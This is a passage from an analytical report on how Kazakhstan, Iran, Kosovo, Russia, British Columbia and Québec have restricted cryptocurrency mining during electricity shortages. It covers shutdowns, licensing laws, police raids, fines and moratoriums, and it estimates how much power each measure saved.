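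Mining recovered as soon as the internet did. By 10 January the large pools were 2.2% below their earlier level, so about four-fifths of the lost hashrate had returned in five days. According to Forkast's *Kazakh crypto miners remain hopeful, assess satellite option amid unrest*, the Kazakh mining company Xive had restarted about half of its machines by then and was looking for a satellite backup. Mining needs so little data that a slow satellite link can be enough, so a second shutdown would probably have stopped fewer machines than the first.

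The internet shutdown was fast because the government could cut off several providers at once without knowing where any mine was. Unlike the power cutoff, it reached unregistered mines as well as registered ones. But it also disconnected everyone else, as the Dagestan test did, and across a whole country.

Alex de Vries, an economist who studies Bitcoin's energy use, told Tully that the sudden loss showed how little the government had succeeded in limiting mining. This criticism is partly unfair, since officials had promised in November to leave registered miners alone. But the loss does show that a very large industry was still running after the rationing and inspections of 2021.

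Cambridge's monthly data understate the disruption. They show Kazakhstan's hashrate falling by only 9%, from 27.31 EH/s in October to 24.79 in January. If registered mines made up 40% of the industry, eight days without power should have lowered Kazakhstan's January average by about 10%, and five days without internet by about another 10% to 15%. Miners may have offset some of this loss by adding machines after October. The sample also changed when ViaBTC, one of the four pools that supplied the data, stopped reporting in November 2021.

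### The 2023 law

Kazakhstan then made miners easier to switch off. Its Law on Digital Assets (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023) was adopted on 6 February and took effect on 1 April. Miners need a three-year licence and must operate outside residential areas, and the government keeps a register of their hardware. They may work only through an accredited pool with its equipment in Kazakhstan, and the pool reports their income to the authorities. These reports give officials information that does not depend on electricity records.

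Changes to the electricity law at the same time restricted where miners could buy power. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Electric Power Industry* allows them four sources:

- auctions, within quotas that KEGOC sets for each part of the grid according to its surplus or shortage;
- power plants that are not connected to the national grid;
- imports, if the grid has room to carry them;
- renewable plants without a long-term contract with the state's central buyer.

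The second option excludes plants that were connected to the grid before 2023. Otherwise, an owner could have disconnected a plant and sold miners the power that other customers relied on.

Miners must also install meters and automatic load-shedding equipment compatible with KEGOC's systems. In another shortage, the grid operator could reduce their load without sending a memo or waiting for them to comply. These rules apply to licensed miners, and the law does not help KEGOC detect a mine hidden behind another customer's connection.

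The rules favor large companies, which can afford suitable sites and negotiate with officials. In July 2022, before the law, 330 mining companies were registered but fewer than half were operating, according to Estecahandy. He expected many of the smaller companies to disappear or sell to larger rivals.

In 2026 the government went further and offered the largest miners a reason to be on the register. Rules of 18 July 2026 on "strategic digital mining" reserve 300 megawatts from a large coal-fired power plant at Ekibastuz, in the north. Miners can buy this power for ten years at no more than the plant's regulated price. To qualify, a company must own a mining centre of at least 150 megawatts and have contracts with at least two telecom operators. Its payment to a national cryptocurrency reserve is

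coins transferred = 10% × (coins mined − cost of electricity − cost of delivering it)

with both costs converted into coins. A miner whose consumption differs by 5% or more from the approved amount, for reasons within its control, loses part of its allocation. Officials will therefore know quite precisely how much power these mines use. But the state will also lose income whenever it switches them off, which could make it more reluctant to do so.

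### Iran's licensed minority

Iran recognised mining as an industry in 2019 and began to license it. Licensed miners paid a special electricity tariff, while people who mined secretly on household or farm connections paid much lower, subsidised rates. On 26 May 2021, after a series of blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining until 22 September. He said that about 85% of the mining in the country was unlicensed. Forkast reports that Iran banned mining repeatedly that year to prevent blackouts.

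If Rouhani's estimate was right, shutting down every licensed mine would have removed at most 15% of the mining load, and officials would have had to find the unlicensed mines to cut the rest. The government had an interest in publicising a high figure for unlicensed mining, since it shifted blame for the blackouts from licensed miners and the state's power plants to lawbreakers. But even if unlicensed mines accounted for only half the load, half the savings from a complete ban would have depended on finding them.

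Data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance seem to show a much more successful crackdown. They put Iran's hashrate at 3.75 EH/s (3.11% of the world total) in August 2021 and 0.23 EH/s (0.12%) in January 2022. By Rouhani's figures, that 94% drop is far larger than closing the licensed mines could have caused. Licensed mines should also have been off in August because of the summer ban, so most of the 3.75 EH/s probably came from unlicensed machines.

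Two simpler explanations could account for much of the fall. Unlicensed miners had good reason to route their traffic through foreign servers, as Chinese miners did after China's ban. And if many Iranians used ViaBTC, they would have disappeared from the map when that pool stopped supplying data. Mining in Iran may still have declined, but the figures cannot show by how much.

The Iranian state has its own reasons to tolerate mining. According to Estecahandy, Iran developed the industry to get around Western sanctions, since bitcoin can pay for imports without passing through foreign banks. Opposition media have also accused the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large business interests, of running or protecting mines. This is hard for outsiders to verify, but if it is true, Iran's electricity companies would face the same problem Kazakhstan's did with the Nazarbayev circle, because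 some of the mines they were supposed to disconnect would belong to people more powerful than themselves.

Iran was still struggling with unauthorised mining in 2026. In June, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reported that the authorities were offering rewards for tips about unauthorised mines. On 2 December, parliament approved the first article of a bill against using electricity, gas or other fuel for mining without permission. Offenders would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they had used, and repeat offenders could go to prison, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). Iran's state broadcaster said that parliament had taken several years to make this an offence.

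The proposed payment would do little to discourage unlicensed mining if few miners are caught. If the authorities catch one miner in five and charge four times the value of the power, miners as a group pay for only 80% of what they use. At twice the value, they pay for 40%. The bill would therefore deter miners mainly through confiscation and prison, unless detection improves a great deal or officials value the power at much more than the subsidised price.

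Osman Salari, of parliament's legal and judicial committee, defended the bill by saying that mining equipment uses as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran. He cannot have meant a single machine, since a machine's 3.5 kilowatts would give each of 440 homes only 8 watts. Iran does have an electricity shortage, and it is no longer limited to summer. Before the vote, a vice-president warned that a lack of gas for power plants could lead to restrictions on businesses and households.

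### Why register at all?

A Kazakh entrepreneur whom Estecahandy calls M. owned several small mines in the south and declared them in 2021 to pay the required rate for electricity. Soon afterwards, electricity company representatives arrived with police officers and told her to stop. When she asked why, one of the officers laughed and said they had found her because she had declared her mines, and that she shouldn't have done so. She knew of undeclared mines nearby that kept running.

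Hers is a single account, but the incentive behind it is easy to calculate. Ignoring fines and prison, a miner gains by registering only if

s × V > d × π + T

where s is the chance that the authorities seize an unregistered machine in a given year, V is what the machine is worth, d is the share of the year that registered machines spend switched off, π is a machine's yearly profit without interruptions, and T is the extra cost of registered power.

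Suppose a machine is worth $3,000 and earns $3,000 a year in profit, and the state switches off registered mines for two months each year. Registering costs the owner $500 in lost profit. If registered power also costs one cent more per kilowatt-hour, the owner of a 3.5-kilowatt machine pays about $256 extra over the other ten months. Registering is therefore cheaper only if the yearly chance of seizure is above 25%. In Malaysia that chance is roughly 19% to 23%.

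Registration did not collapse in Kazakhstan, however. Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February* counts 69 registered mining companies in January 2022, and Estecahandy counts 330 in July. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the 330 were inactive. The raids of February and March had made it riskier to stay unregistered, which could have outweighed the effect of the cutoff. Some miners left instead. Sharma cites reports that nearly a third of legal mines had moved out of the country by March.

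A government that wants to be able to stop mines quickly must therefore make registration worthwhile between emergencies. It can offer registered miners cheaper power, as Kazakhstan now does for the largest, or pay them for the hours when it switches them off. It can also pursue unregistered mines hard enough that hiding is worse for a miner than an occasional shutdown. Iran charged licensed miners more for their power and switched them off in shortages, so they had little reason to stay registered except fear of an inspection.

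## Kosovo's emergency ban during the 2021 energy crisis

In the winter of 2021–22, Kosovo's government banned all cryptocurrency mining, one week after declaring an energy emergency. Kazakhstan and Iran switched off licensed miners first, but Kosovo could not do this because it had no mining law and so no licences. Police started raiding mines within days, but the machines they had seized by 12 January would have drawn less than a megawatt, while the country was short of at least 200 megawatts.

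### The shortage

Kosovo has 1.8 million people and gets more than 90% of its domestic electricity from two old coal plants, Kosovo A and Kosovo B. Units at both plants failed in December 2021, when cold weather was raising demand and European power prices were soaring. The Energy Regulatory Office's *Annual Report 2021* puts that month's import costs at €32.3 million for the distribution company, KEDS, and the main supplier, KESCO. The regulator had allowed KESCO €14.5 million for imports for the entire tariff year.

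Even so, the companies did not buy enough, and Kosovo drew the rest from the continental European grid without permission. At times this covered more than 40% of demand. European grid coordinators told Kosovo to stop immediately. Power cuts began on 22 December, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022), and the government allocated €20 million to subsidise imports.

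### A ban without a mining law

The government declared the emergency on 24 December. Its decision, *Vendim për masat e emergjencës në furnizimin e energjisë* (Government of Kosovo, 2021), relied on Article 25 of the energy law, which allows emergency limits on electricity supply. The measures took effect at once and could last up to 60 days. Parliament had seven days to reject them, and could extend them by 30 days at a time for up to 180 more days.

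The decision also set up a ten-member committee from ministries, regulators and the power companies. The committee would recommend measures to the economy minister, Artane Rizvanolli, whose orders would bind public institutions and energy companies. The decision lists possible measures, including limits on electricity trading and on commercial activities tied to particular energy sources, but does not mention mining.

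The committee recommended a ban on mining, which Rizvanolli adopted on 31 December and announced on 4 January. In a reply to the press, published in Periskopi's *Government*, the government argued that miners were using state-subsidised imported power, and that they created no jobs and paid no tax, since no law regulated them. Yet on 3 December the tax administration had told people with cryptocurrency income to declare it and pay tax, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo’s Energy Crisis Halts Cryptocurrency Production* (2022).

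Arber Jashari, a legal expert, told Prishtina Insight's publisher that the ban lacked a sufficient legal basis. The government could restrict electricity, but a ban on mining itself seemed to need a law, and a bill drafted in October was still before parliament. The difference mattered mainly to miners who weren't using the grid, such as those with solar panels or those whose machines were switched off when police confiscated them. When the government renewed the ban in August 2022, it prohibited the "use of electricity for cryptocurrency mining", which fits the energy law better.

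### The first raids

*Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to save electricity* (Bytyci, 2022) reported that Rizvanolli told all law enforcement agencies to shut down cryptocurrency mining, which other institutions would help locate. The agencies had no register of miners to start from. In RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times*, Ardian Alaj, co-owner of a cryptocurrency exchange in the capital, Pristina, said that mining machines use electricity just as refrigerators and televisions do, and that it was "impossible to single them out".

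Police and ministers announced these seizures in the first week:

| Date (2022) | Place | Seized |
|---|---|---|
| Before 8 January | Two operations in mainly Albanian areas | 70 pieces of equipment |
| 8 January | Leposavić, in the north | 272 machines |
| 8 January | North of Pristina | 39 machines, 35 of them working |
| 8–9 January | Vushtrri | 6 pieces of equipment |
| 9 January | A vehicle near Drenas | 116 graphics cards and other parts |

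By 12 January the total seized was nearly 430 devices, according to RFE/RL. The individual seizures add up to 387 without the graphics cards and 503 with them, so the official total must count some parts differently.

Customs became involved after an early seizure, when a prosecutor suggested that its officers investigate the equipment. They then joined police in the Leposavić raid, according to Invezz's *Kosovo police confiscate over 300 crypto mining rigs amid energy crisis* (2022). Near Pristina, police helped KEDS seize the 39 machines. In the northern municipality of Zubin Potok, residents went to the police after repeated power problems damaged their household appliances. Officers found 11 machines in a house whose owner was away, according to Euronews Albania's *Police confiscate cryptocurrency production equipment in Zubin Potok*.

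### The northern municipalities

Officials believed that most mining took place in four northern municipalities: North Mitrovica, Zvečan, Zubin Potok and Leposavić. Most people there are Serbs who do not recognise Kosovo's independence, and residents had not paid for electricity since 1999. Prishtina Insight reported that people rented out attics, basements, garages and whole houses to miners.

Until 2017, customers elsewhere in Kosovo paid for the north's electricity through their bills. The Energy Regulatory Office ended this after the ombudsman raised the issue and a court issued an interim order. The grid operator, KOSTT, then took the north's power from the European grid and ran up a debt. News reports in January 2022 put the cost of northern electricity at about €12 million a year, but the regulator's figure for 2021, when prices were much higher, is €41.8 million.

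Police were able to operate in the north. They arrested one person in the Leposavić raid, the largest of the campaign's first week, and The Journal's *Kosovo seizes hundreds of cryptocurrency mining devices* quotes the interior minister as saying it ended without incident. In April 2023 they seized another 174 machines in Zubin Potok and 20 more two days later, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo seizes nearly 200 crypto mining devices in Serb majority north*. The first April raid fell on Orthodox Good Friday, and Serbia's government office for Kosovo called it harassment of Serbs. An aide to Kosovo's president replied that Serbia was openly supporting crime, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Police in Kosovo Seize Crypto Mining Rigs From Serbs*.

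It was harder to know which buildings to raid. A utility can look for mines by comparing a customer's consumption with past bills or the type of contract, but nobody was billing customers in the north. The regulator had long recorded the area's entire consumption as a loss, so a mine's electricity looked the same on paper as a household's. Officials also could not threaten to cancel a miner's supply contract. Cutting power to whole towns would have stopped the mines, but it would also have left thousands of Serb households without electricity in winter, at a time of high tension with Pristina.

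### How much power the ban could have saved

Finance minister Hekuran Murati said the 272 Leposavić machines used about 300,000 kilowatt-hours a month, as much as 500 homes. That is a constant load of 417 kilowatts, or 1.53 kilowatts per machine, which is plausible for the models Invezz lists, all versions of the Antminer S9, an old Bitcoin machine. Together they made about 3,740 trillion guesses per second, so they used 111 joules per trillion guesses, far more than the 2021 world average of 63.6.

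Murati valued their electricity at €60,000 to €120,000 a month at import prices. Given the size of the Bitcoin network in January 2022, the machines would have earned about half a bitcoin a month, then worth roughly €20,000. The state was therefore paying three to six times as much for the power as the miners could earn from it. This is a good economic reason to stop the mining, but it is not evidence that mining caused the blackouts.

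To test that, mining has to be compared with the shortage. The regulator expected KESCO's customers to need 4,531 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in the tariff year, an average load of 517 megawatts. If Kosovo lacked 40% of that, the gap was

0.4 × 517 MW = 207 MW

The real gap was probably larger, because this leaves out network losses, the north and the largest customers, and because demand is higher in winter.

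| | Average load |
|---|---|
| Shortage, low estimate | 207 MW |
| All electricity use in the north, planned for 2022 | 42 MW |
| 429 seized devices, at 1.53 kW each | 0.66 MW |

The seized equipment accounted for about 0.3% of the shortage. Even if mining had used all the electricity consumed in the north, stopping it would have reduced the shortage by only a fifth. Mines also operated elsewhere, but causing the whole shortage would have taken about 135,000 machines like those in Leposavić, or roughly one for every five KESCO customers. DW's *Pulling the plug on crypto miners* (2022) overstated mining's role by attributing blackouts across the country to it. Broken power plants, expensive imports and electric heating explain much more of the shortage.

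The financial savings were similarly small. According to RFE/RL, Rizvanolli said the seizures would save taxpayers "tens of thousands of euros a month". That is consistent with Murati's figures, but even €120,000 is 0.4% of what imports cost in December.

These calculations cover only the machines that police seized. The ban may have saved more electricity by scaring other miners into switching off, but nobody seems to have measured that. The annual electricity plans don't forecast a lasting drop in the north. After a year of raids, planners still expected consumption there to rise, from 367.1 GWh in 2022 to 379.1 GWh in 2023, according to Periskopi's *THE ZER sees the state pay electricity for the north* (2022).

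Emergency powers had allowed the government to skip the slowest step, passing a law, but officials still had to find the mines one building at a time. In Sichuan, by contrast, the grid company had already listed suspected sites when the order came.

### How miners reacted

Some miners stopped before police reached them. A man in North Mitrovica whom RFE/RL calls Dragan had earned up to €2,000 a month from machines on his balcony, but said he was stopping because he feared losing equipment worth €20,000 to €30,000. Others tried to sell their equipment. In Bloomberg's *Kosovo’s Bitcoin Miners Selling Equipment After Government Ban* (2022), Alaj described several such cases, but only "minimal cases" of miners moving to neighboring countries. Moving made little sense for people whose main advantage was free electricity.

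The ban was harder on people who had bought their machines legally. Importers had paid about 29.5% in customs duty and tax, and one miner said people had taken out loans for their equipment. Sellers were still advertising new machines online the day after the announcement, including 100 Antminers. A buyer in the north might reasonably have expected to keep mining, since seizures were few and electricity was free.

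Later market changes make it hard to judge how many miners the ban drove out permanently. Bitcoin's price fell sharply during 2022, and the end of Ethereum mining that September hurt Kosovo's GPU miners. Mining would probably have declined in the second half of the year even without the ban.

### From a ban to rules on electricity

Parliament extended the first emergency by a month, so it ended in late March 2022. The government had said the ban would remain until a new decision lifted it, but the ban's authority was doubtful once the emergency had ended. On 1 August the government declared a second emergency and banned mining again, according to the Kosovo Ministry of Economy's *The government approves emergency measures in energy supply* (2022). Balkan Green Energy News' *Kosovo adopts emergency measures to secure electricity supply* (2022) reports that parliament approved the measures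 with 61 votes out of 120 and none against.

Even with every extension the law allows, the second emergency would have ended in early April 2023, about two weeks before the raids in Zubin Potok. Unless the government had declared another emergency, police needed other grounds for those raids, such as the use of unpaid electricity.

A permanent law followed in October 2024 and took effect that December. The Assembly of Kosovo's *Law No. 08/L-295 on Crypto-Assets* (2024) makes mining legal for licensed operators who buy electricity on the open market or generate their own from renewable sources. The central bank issues the licences and publishes a register, which should give the authorities the list of miners they lacked in 2022. A private person who mines without a licence faces a fine of €500 to €1,500, less than Dragan said he could earn in a month. Penalties for illegal electricity supply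 apply separately.

Charging miners market prices would have stopped only some of them in 2022. The Leposavić machines would have lost money at any price near Murati's import prices. A miner with 40 GPUs told Bytyci that he paid about €170 a month for electricity and made a profit of €2,400. At household rates, €170 would buy about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Murati's import prices would have raised his bill to between €640 and €1,280, and he could still have made more than €1,200 a month.

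The rule also depends on people paying for their power. Periskopi's *COMM STT* (2024) reports that a new supplier, Elektrosever, took responsibility for the north's consumption on 1 January 2024. By mid-April, a quarter of northern households had agreed to sign contracts, according to an interview with the regulator's chairman reported by Prishtina Insight. But Periskopi's *Residents in the north spent over 8m euros in electricity* reports that northern residents used €8 million of electricity in the first seven months of the year and paid only about €600,000. With more than 90% of the bill unpaid, most of the north's electricity was still free in practice, so miners there had little reason to buy it on the open market.

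## Russia's bans by region and season

Russia legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2024 and told miners to register, then banned mining in places that were short of electricity. In parts of Siberia, the first bans applied only in winter. By August 2026, bans covered all or part of 16 regions by Russia's count, which includes four regions in occupied Ukraine. Mining nationwide kept growing.

### The register

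President Vladimir Putin signed the mining law in 2024. Companies and entrepreneurs on a government register may mine, and private individuals may mine without registering if they stay below a limit on electricity use, according to The Block's *Russian decree bans crypto mining across Moscow region through 2032* (2026). The Federal Tax Service keeps the register, which also lists hosting companies, according to OSW's *The Kremlin attempts to take control of Russia’s cryptocurrency market*. A November 2024 decree requires miners to tell the tax service how many coins they receive and at which digital addresses.

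In July 2025 officials started a registry of mining equipment, partly to measure how much electricity it uses. Since 30 May 2026, hosting companies and miners who run their own sites have also had to supply the IP addresses they mine from. Those who don't can lose their registration and the right to mine for up to a year, according to Acsour's *New Requirements for Miners from May 30, 2026*. The addresses could help investigators separate lawful mining traffic from the rest, but the penalty doesn't affect miners who never registered.

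The government told parliament in March 2026 that about 50,000 people and companies might be mining and that 1,489 of them, or 3%, had registered, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes bill criminalizing illegal cryptocurrency mining on first reading* (2026). That percentage probably understates compliance, because some of the 50,000 may be home miners who use too little power to have to register. Registered miners also likely account for much more than 3% of the mining load, since large mines are the hardest to hide. In Kazakhstan, registered mines made up about 40% of the estimated load.

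### How a region gets a ban

Regional officials often start the process. The governor of Irkutsk asked for the year-round ban there, and the Moscow region's energy ministry proposed the one around the capital. A government commission on electricity supply recommends a ban, the Energy Ministry drafts a decree and the prime minister signs it. Grid companies then have to disconnect the mines.

The first decree, of 23 December 2024, banned mining until 15 March 2031 in six North Caucasus republics and the four occupied Ukrainian regions, according to Acsour's *The government has banned mining in 10 regions until 2031* (2025). In parts of Irkutsk, Buryatia and the Trans-Baikal Territory, all in south-eastern Siberia, the decree banned mining only when electricity demand peaks. The first winter ban ran from 1 January to 15 March 2025, and later ones were to start each year on 15 November.

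| Territory | Type of ban | Planned start | Actual start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten regions in the North Caucasus and occupied Ukraine | Year-round | 1 December 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 15 March 2031 |
| Parts of Irkutsk, Buryatia and Trans-Baikal | Winter only | 1 December 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Replaced by year-round bans |
| Southern Irkutsk | Year-round | – | 7 April 2025 | 15 March 2031 |
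| Parts of Buryatia and Trans-Baikal | Year-round | 1 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 15 March 2031 |
| Moscow, the Moscow region and parts of Kursk | Year-round | July 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 31 December 2032 |

The planned dates for the first two rows come from www1.ru (2024) and the one for Buryatia and Trans-Baikal from DL News. The government missed every date by two weeks to three months. In May 2025 the energy minister, Sergei Tsivilyov, said the ban in Buryatia and Trans-Baikal would come "shortly", according to TASS's *Buryatia, Trans-Baikal Region to set year-round mining ban*. It started ten months later. It applies to 19 districts of Buryatia and 14 of Trans-Baikal, including both regional capitals, according to Acsour's *Five-Year Mining Ban in Buryatia and Trans-Baikal Region* (2026).

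The Moscow decree took effect faster. Российская газета (2026), the government's newspaper, reported that the Energy Ministry published the draft on 26 June 2026. The final text is dated 25 July, appeared on 31 July and took effect on 15 August. Miners had seven weeks' notice from the draft and 15 days from the final text, whereas the listed mines in Sichuan had less than two days. The decree also bans mining in eight districts and one town of the Kursk region, on the Ukrainian border. Российская газета later gave the ban's end date as 2031, but Interfax's *Russian govt to introduce ban on cryptocurrency mining in Moscow region* (2026) and state television both give 2032.

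In March 2025 the government exempted miners in the banned areas who generate their own electricity and have official approval, according to ForkLog. The exemption fits the purpose of the bans, since a mine doesn't strain the grid if it actually runs on its own power.

Some power companies may have mixed motives for enforcing the bans, because a company that has to disconnect mines could be running some itself. In September 2026 the antimonopoly service drafted rules that would forbid electricity companies from managing mining sites, according to Vedomosti (2026).

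### Did the winter switch work?

Igor Kobzev, the governor of Irkutsk, said the first winter ban had freed 320 megawatts, according to The Moscow Times' *Irkutsk Bans Cryptocurrency Mining in Region’s South Until 2031* (2025). That is enough power to run about 91,000 machines at 3.5 kilowatts each, and a little under half of what Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off with its January 2022 memo. Kobzev was arguing for a longer ban at the time, so he had reason to present the first one as a success.

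In principle, miners should be more willing to obey a winter ban than a permanent one. The winter ban runs from 15 November to 15 March, a third of the year. Suppose a machine is worth $3,000 and earns a profit of $3,000 a year, as in the Kazakh example. Obeying a winter ban costs its owner $1,000, so obeying is the better choice if the chance of losing the machine to a raid is above one in three. Obeying a year-round ban costs $3,000, so even certain seizure would only cancel out the gain from mining in secret. Moving the machine to another region is hardly worth the trouble for four months of mining.

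A grid company can also easily check whether a known mine is obeying the ban, because its load should drop on 15 November. But the machines stay in place with a working connection, so someone has to keep checking all winter, every year. A winter ban is no easier to enforce than a permanent one against mines the grid company doesn't know about.

Russia nevertheless replaced the winter bans in all three regions, after one winter in Irkutsk and after two in the others. Disobedience does not seem to have been the main reason, at least in Irkutsk, where Kobzev praised the results but complained that mining still put an "excessively high load" on the system. The winter ban could relieve the seasonal peak, but it could not free capacity for new factories or housing estates, which need power all year.

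Following southern Irkutsk's winter ban with a year-round one may make future temporary bans harder to enforce, because miners who expect a temporary ban to become permanent have more reason to leave or hide when it is announced. Miners there who had waited out the winter could work for about three weeks before the year-round ban began. DL News reports that the government had insisted earlier in 2025 that no more bans were coming, and that industrial miners felt "vulnerable".

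### Penalties came after the bans

For more than 16 months Russia had bans but no dedicated fines for breaking them. By mid-May 2026, parliament had given a first reading to a bill on fines. On 27 May it gave a first reading to a second bill, which would make some unregistered mining a crime. The table gives the main penalties from Acsour's *Draft Law on Fines for Illegal Mining Passes First Reading* (2026) and KKMP's *The State Duma passed a bill criminalizing illegal cryptocurrency mining*. A million roubles is about $12,500.

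| Offence | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|
| Private person mining in a banned area | Fine of 100,000–150,000 roubles and loss of the equipment |
| Company mining in a banned area | Fine of 1–2 million roubles or suspension for up to 90 days, and loss of the equipment |
| Unregistered mining with damage above 3.5 million roubles, or significant income | Fine of up to 1.5 million roubles, community service or up to two years' forced labor |
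| The same by an organised group, or with damage above 13.5 million roubles or very large income | Fine of up to 2.5 million roubles, or up to five years' forced labor or prison |

These penalties were still not fully in force in late August 2026, according to Rufat Abyasov, an investment adviser quoted in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета (2026). Until they are, the authorities have to rely on older rules against illegal connections and unmetered electricity. Those rules don't apply to a miner in a banned area who pays for power, although the grid company can still disconnect the site.

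The criminal bill punishes mining without registration but not mining in a banned region, so a registered company that kept working in southern Irkutsk would face only the fine and the loss of its machines. The fine would matter little to a large mine, but confiscation would be a much larger loss. A 10-megawatt site with machines of average efficiency for mid-2024 would have earned about $300,000 a month at mid-November 2026 prices, so the maximum fine of $25,000 is less than three days' revenue.

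Offenders could avoid criminal liability by paying for the damage. According to Kommersant (2026), the finance ministry proposed a similar exemption in November for first offenders under a separate bill on illegal cryptocurrency trading. They would have to pay twice the damage or income.

### The Kemerovo case

The Siberian region of Kemerovo has no mining ban, so a prosecution there relied on the older rules against electricity theft. In November 2025, employees of the local power company found a trailer near the regional capital where mining machines were running on unmetered electricity. They reported it to the regional office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

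The trailer held 39 machines, connected to bypass the meters. The FSB and police identified three men, aged 38, 41 and 46, and searches of their homes found nine more machines in two houses. Police say that two of the men had started the business and paid the third, who knew how to connect equipment directly to a transformer substation. He also set up the internet connection and kept the machines running.

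Potapova reports that by late June 2026, seven months after the discovery, the three faced a criminal charge of causing property damage by deception. Police put the power company's loss at more than 5 million roubles. In the sawmill case from the same district, the utility valued 1.125 million kilowatt-hours at 13.7 million roubles, or about 12 roubles per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 39 machines would have used 5 million roubles' worth of electricity in four to six months, depending on their model.

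Under the new bill, damage of 5 million roubles would be enough for a criminal case if the men were unregistered, and a court could imprison them for up to five years if it considered them an organised group. The sawmill's losses just exceed the higher threshold of 13.5 million. But someone stealing power for a single 3.5-kilowatt machine would need more than nine years to cause 3.5 million roubles of damage. Most home miners would therefore face only fines under the bill, unless their income is high enough for a criminal case.

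### How miners responded

The Energy Ministry justified the Moscow ban by saying that power-hungry mines were connecting to the grid in areas without a year-round ban. It did not say where the mines had come from, but the pattern would fit with miners leaving Siberia. Sergei Voropanov, the Moscow region's energy minister, put mining's load on the capital's grid at 1 gigawatt, three times what the winter ban had freed in Irkutsk, so some of those mines must have been new or there all along. The Moscow ban may push miners into regions that still allow mining, and the government would then have to extend the bans again.

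Other miners stayed and hid. When the internet was cut in 2025 in two villages in Dagestan, where mining had been illegal since January of that year, electricity demand fell by about as much as 900 mining machines use. Outside the banned areas, police seized more than 2,700 machines in St Petersburg in autumn 2025, according to a headline listed by TheEnergyMag. CNews (2026) reports that a company founded by a local politician in Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, had mined in a forest while posing as an apiary. The authorities froze his property and his business partner's. In Moscow, a former deputy head of the Butyrka jail received almost three years of forced labor for setting up a mining operation in the jail's psychiatric hospital, according to Channel One (2026).

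Cheap household electricity also keeps unlicensed mining profitable. Abyasov says electricity suppliers report unusual household consumption to the tax service and prosecutors, and that a flat's constant load stands out without a special search. But suppliers have to check the data and act on them, and they evidently did not do so in time in the Dagestani villages.

Rosseti, the main grid company, attributed losses of 4.7 billion roubles in 2025 to illegal miners, according to Acsour. At the sawmill's price, that is 386 million kilowatt-hours, or a constant load of 44 megawatts. Undetected theft would add to this, but even a total several times larger would be far below the gigawatt of mining in Moscow alone. Most Russian mining therefore probably runs on paid-for electricity, so grid companies could disconnect much of it without a raid.

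Russia ranked second in the world in Bitcoin mining in 2025, behind the United States, according to OSW. That put it ahead of China, which had about 145 EH/s in October. Cambridge's map had shown Russia at 8.74 EH/s in January 2022. By the method used for China, Russian mines would have drawn at least 2.8 gigawatts, so the 320 megawatts freed in Irkutsk was at most about 11% of the country's mining load. The bans were meant to protect particular grids, and mining remained legal in most of the country, so the ranking does not show that they failed.

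## Refusing new capacity: New York, Québec and other democracies

Russia's regional bans closed mines that were already running. Democracies have mostly used milder moratoriums, which withhold permits or grid connections from new mines for a limited time and usually let existing machines keep running. Québec stopped accepting new miners in 2018, and British Columbia and New York followed in 2022. British Columbia's measure took a week to come into force, but New York spent more than three years trying to close a single existing mine, which was allowed to operate throughout.

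### British Columbia's pause

BC Hydro, a state-owned company, supplies about 95% of British Columbia's electricity. By 2022 it had an unprecedented number of applications from miners, but it could not simply turn them away, because the law obliges it to serve customers without "undue discrimination". The judgment in Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025) dates each step the province took to suspend this duty:

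- 3 October 2022: BC Hydro gave the energy ministry details of existing mines and pending applications.
- 21 December: The provincial cabinet ordered the Utilities Commission, which regulates BC Hydro, to suspend the duty for new mines within ten days. The suspension would last 18 months.
- 28 December: The commission issued the order.
- 23 January 2023: BC Hydro told Conifex, a forestry and power company, that two of its projects had lost their places in the queue for connections.

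Each Conifex project would have drawn 150 megawatts. The trial judge cited an estimate that all the proposed mines together would have used 16 million megawatt-hours a year, a constant load of 1.8 gigawatts. That is about as much as Kazakhstan's entire mining industry used at its peak. Many of these mines would probably never have opened, and Conifex had dropped another site early on. But officials stopped them with only a few documents, without having to find or disconnect any mines.

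Conifex argued that the order discriminated against miners because of what they used electricity for, that it defeated the purpose of the utilities law, and that the commission should have held a hearing first. The trial judge rejected all three arguments in February 2024. He found that a utility may treat customers differently if their consumption differs, and that no existing customer resembled a large mine, which needs huge amounts of power around the clock. The commission would have needed a hearing to act on its own, but the law let the cabinet override that requirement. He also accepted that the cabinet could pause connections for broad policy reasons, though he thought a complete moratorium would require new legislation.

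In *BC Supreme Court upholds temporary “freeze” on cryptocurrency interconnections* (2024), the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expected the ruling to matter beyond mining. AI data centres also use a lot of power day and night, so a government could defend a pause on them with much the same reasoning.

The appeal court ruled against Conifex in March 2025, eight months after the original pause expired. By then the legislature had given the cabinet an explicit power over mining connections, and the cabinet had used it to refuse the same two projects for another 18 months. The province has since made its ban on new mining connections permanent. Neither the original pause nor the permanent ban required existing mines to close, and the pause also spared a smaller Conifex project that was further along in the queue.

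### Québec's quota

In 2018, Québec's government ordered its state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, to halt power sales to miners, according to Electricity Forum's *Quebec Halts Crypto Mining Electricity Requests*. The utility had received sudden requests for several thousand megawatts, more than it could supply. On 14 June, Hydro-Québec asked the province's energy regulator to set special rates and conditions for miners (Régie de l'énergie, 2019).

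Four days later, the Régie issued a provisional order that created a separate class of customer for mining and set a rate of 15 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, intended as a deterrent. Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining* explains that this rate applied to existing customers who switched to mining or expanded it. Without it, a factory with a large supply contract could have started mining without applying for a new connection. The rate was then equivalent to about US$115 per megawatt-hour, two and a half times what the median firm in the Cambridge survey paid.

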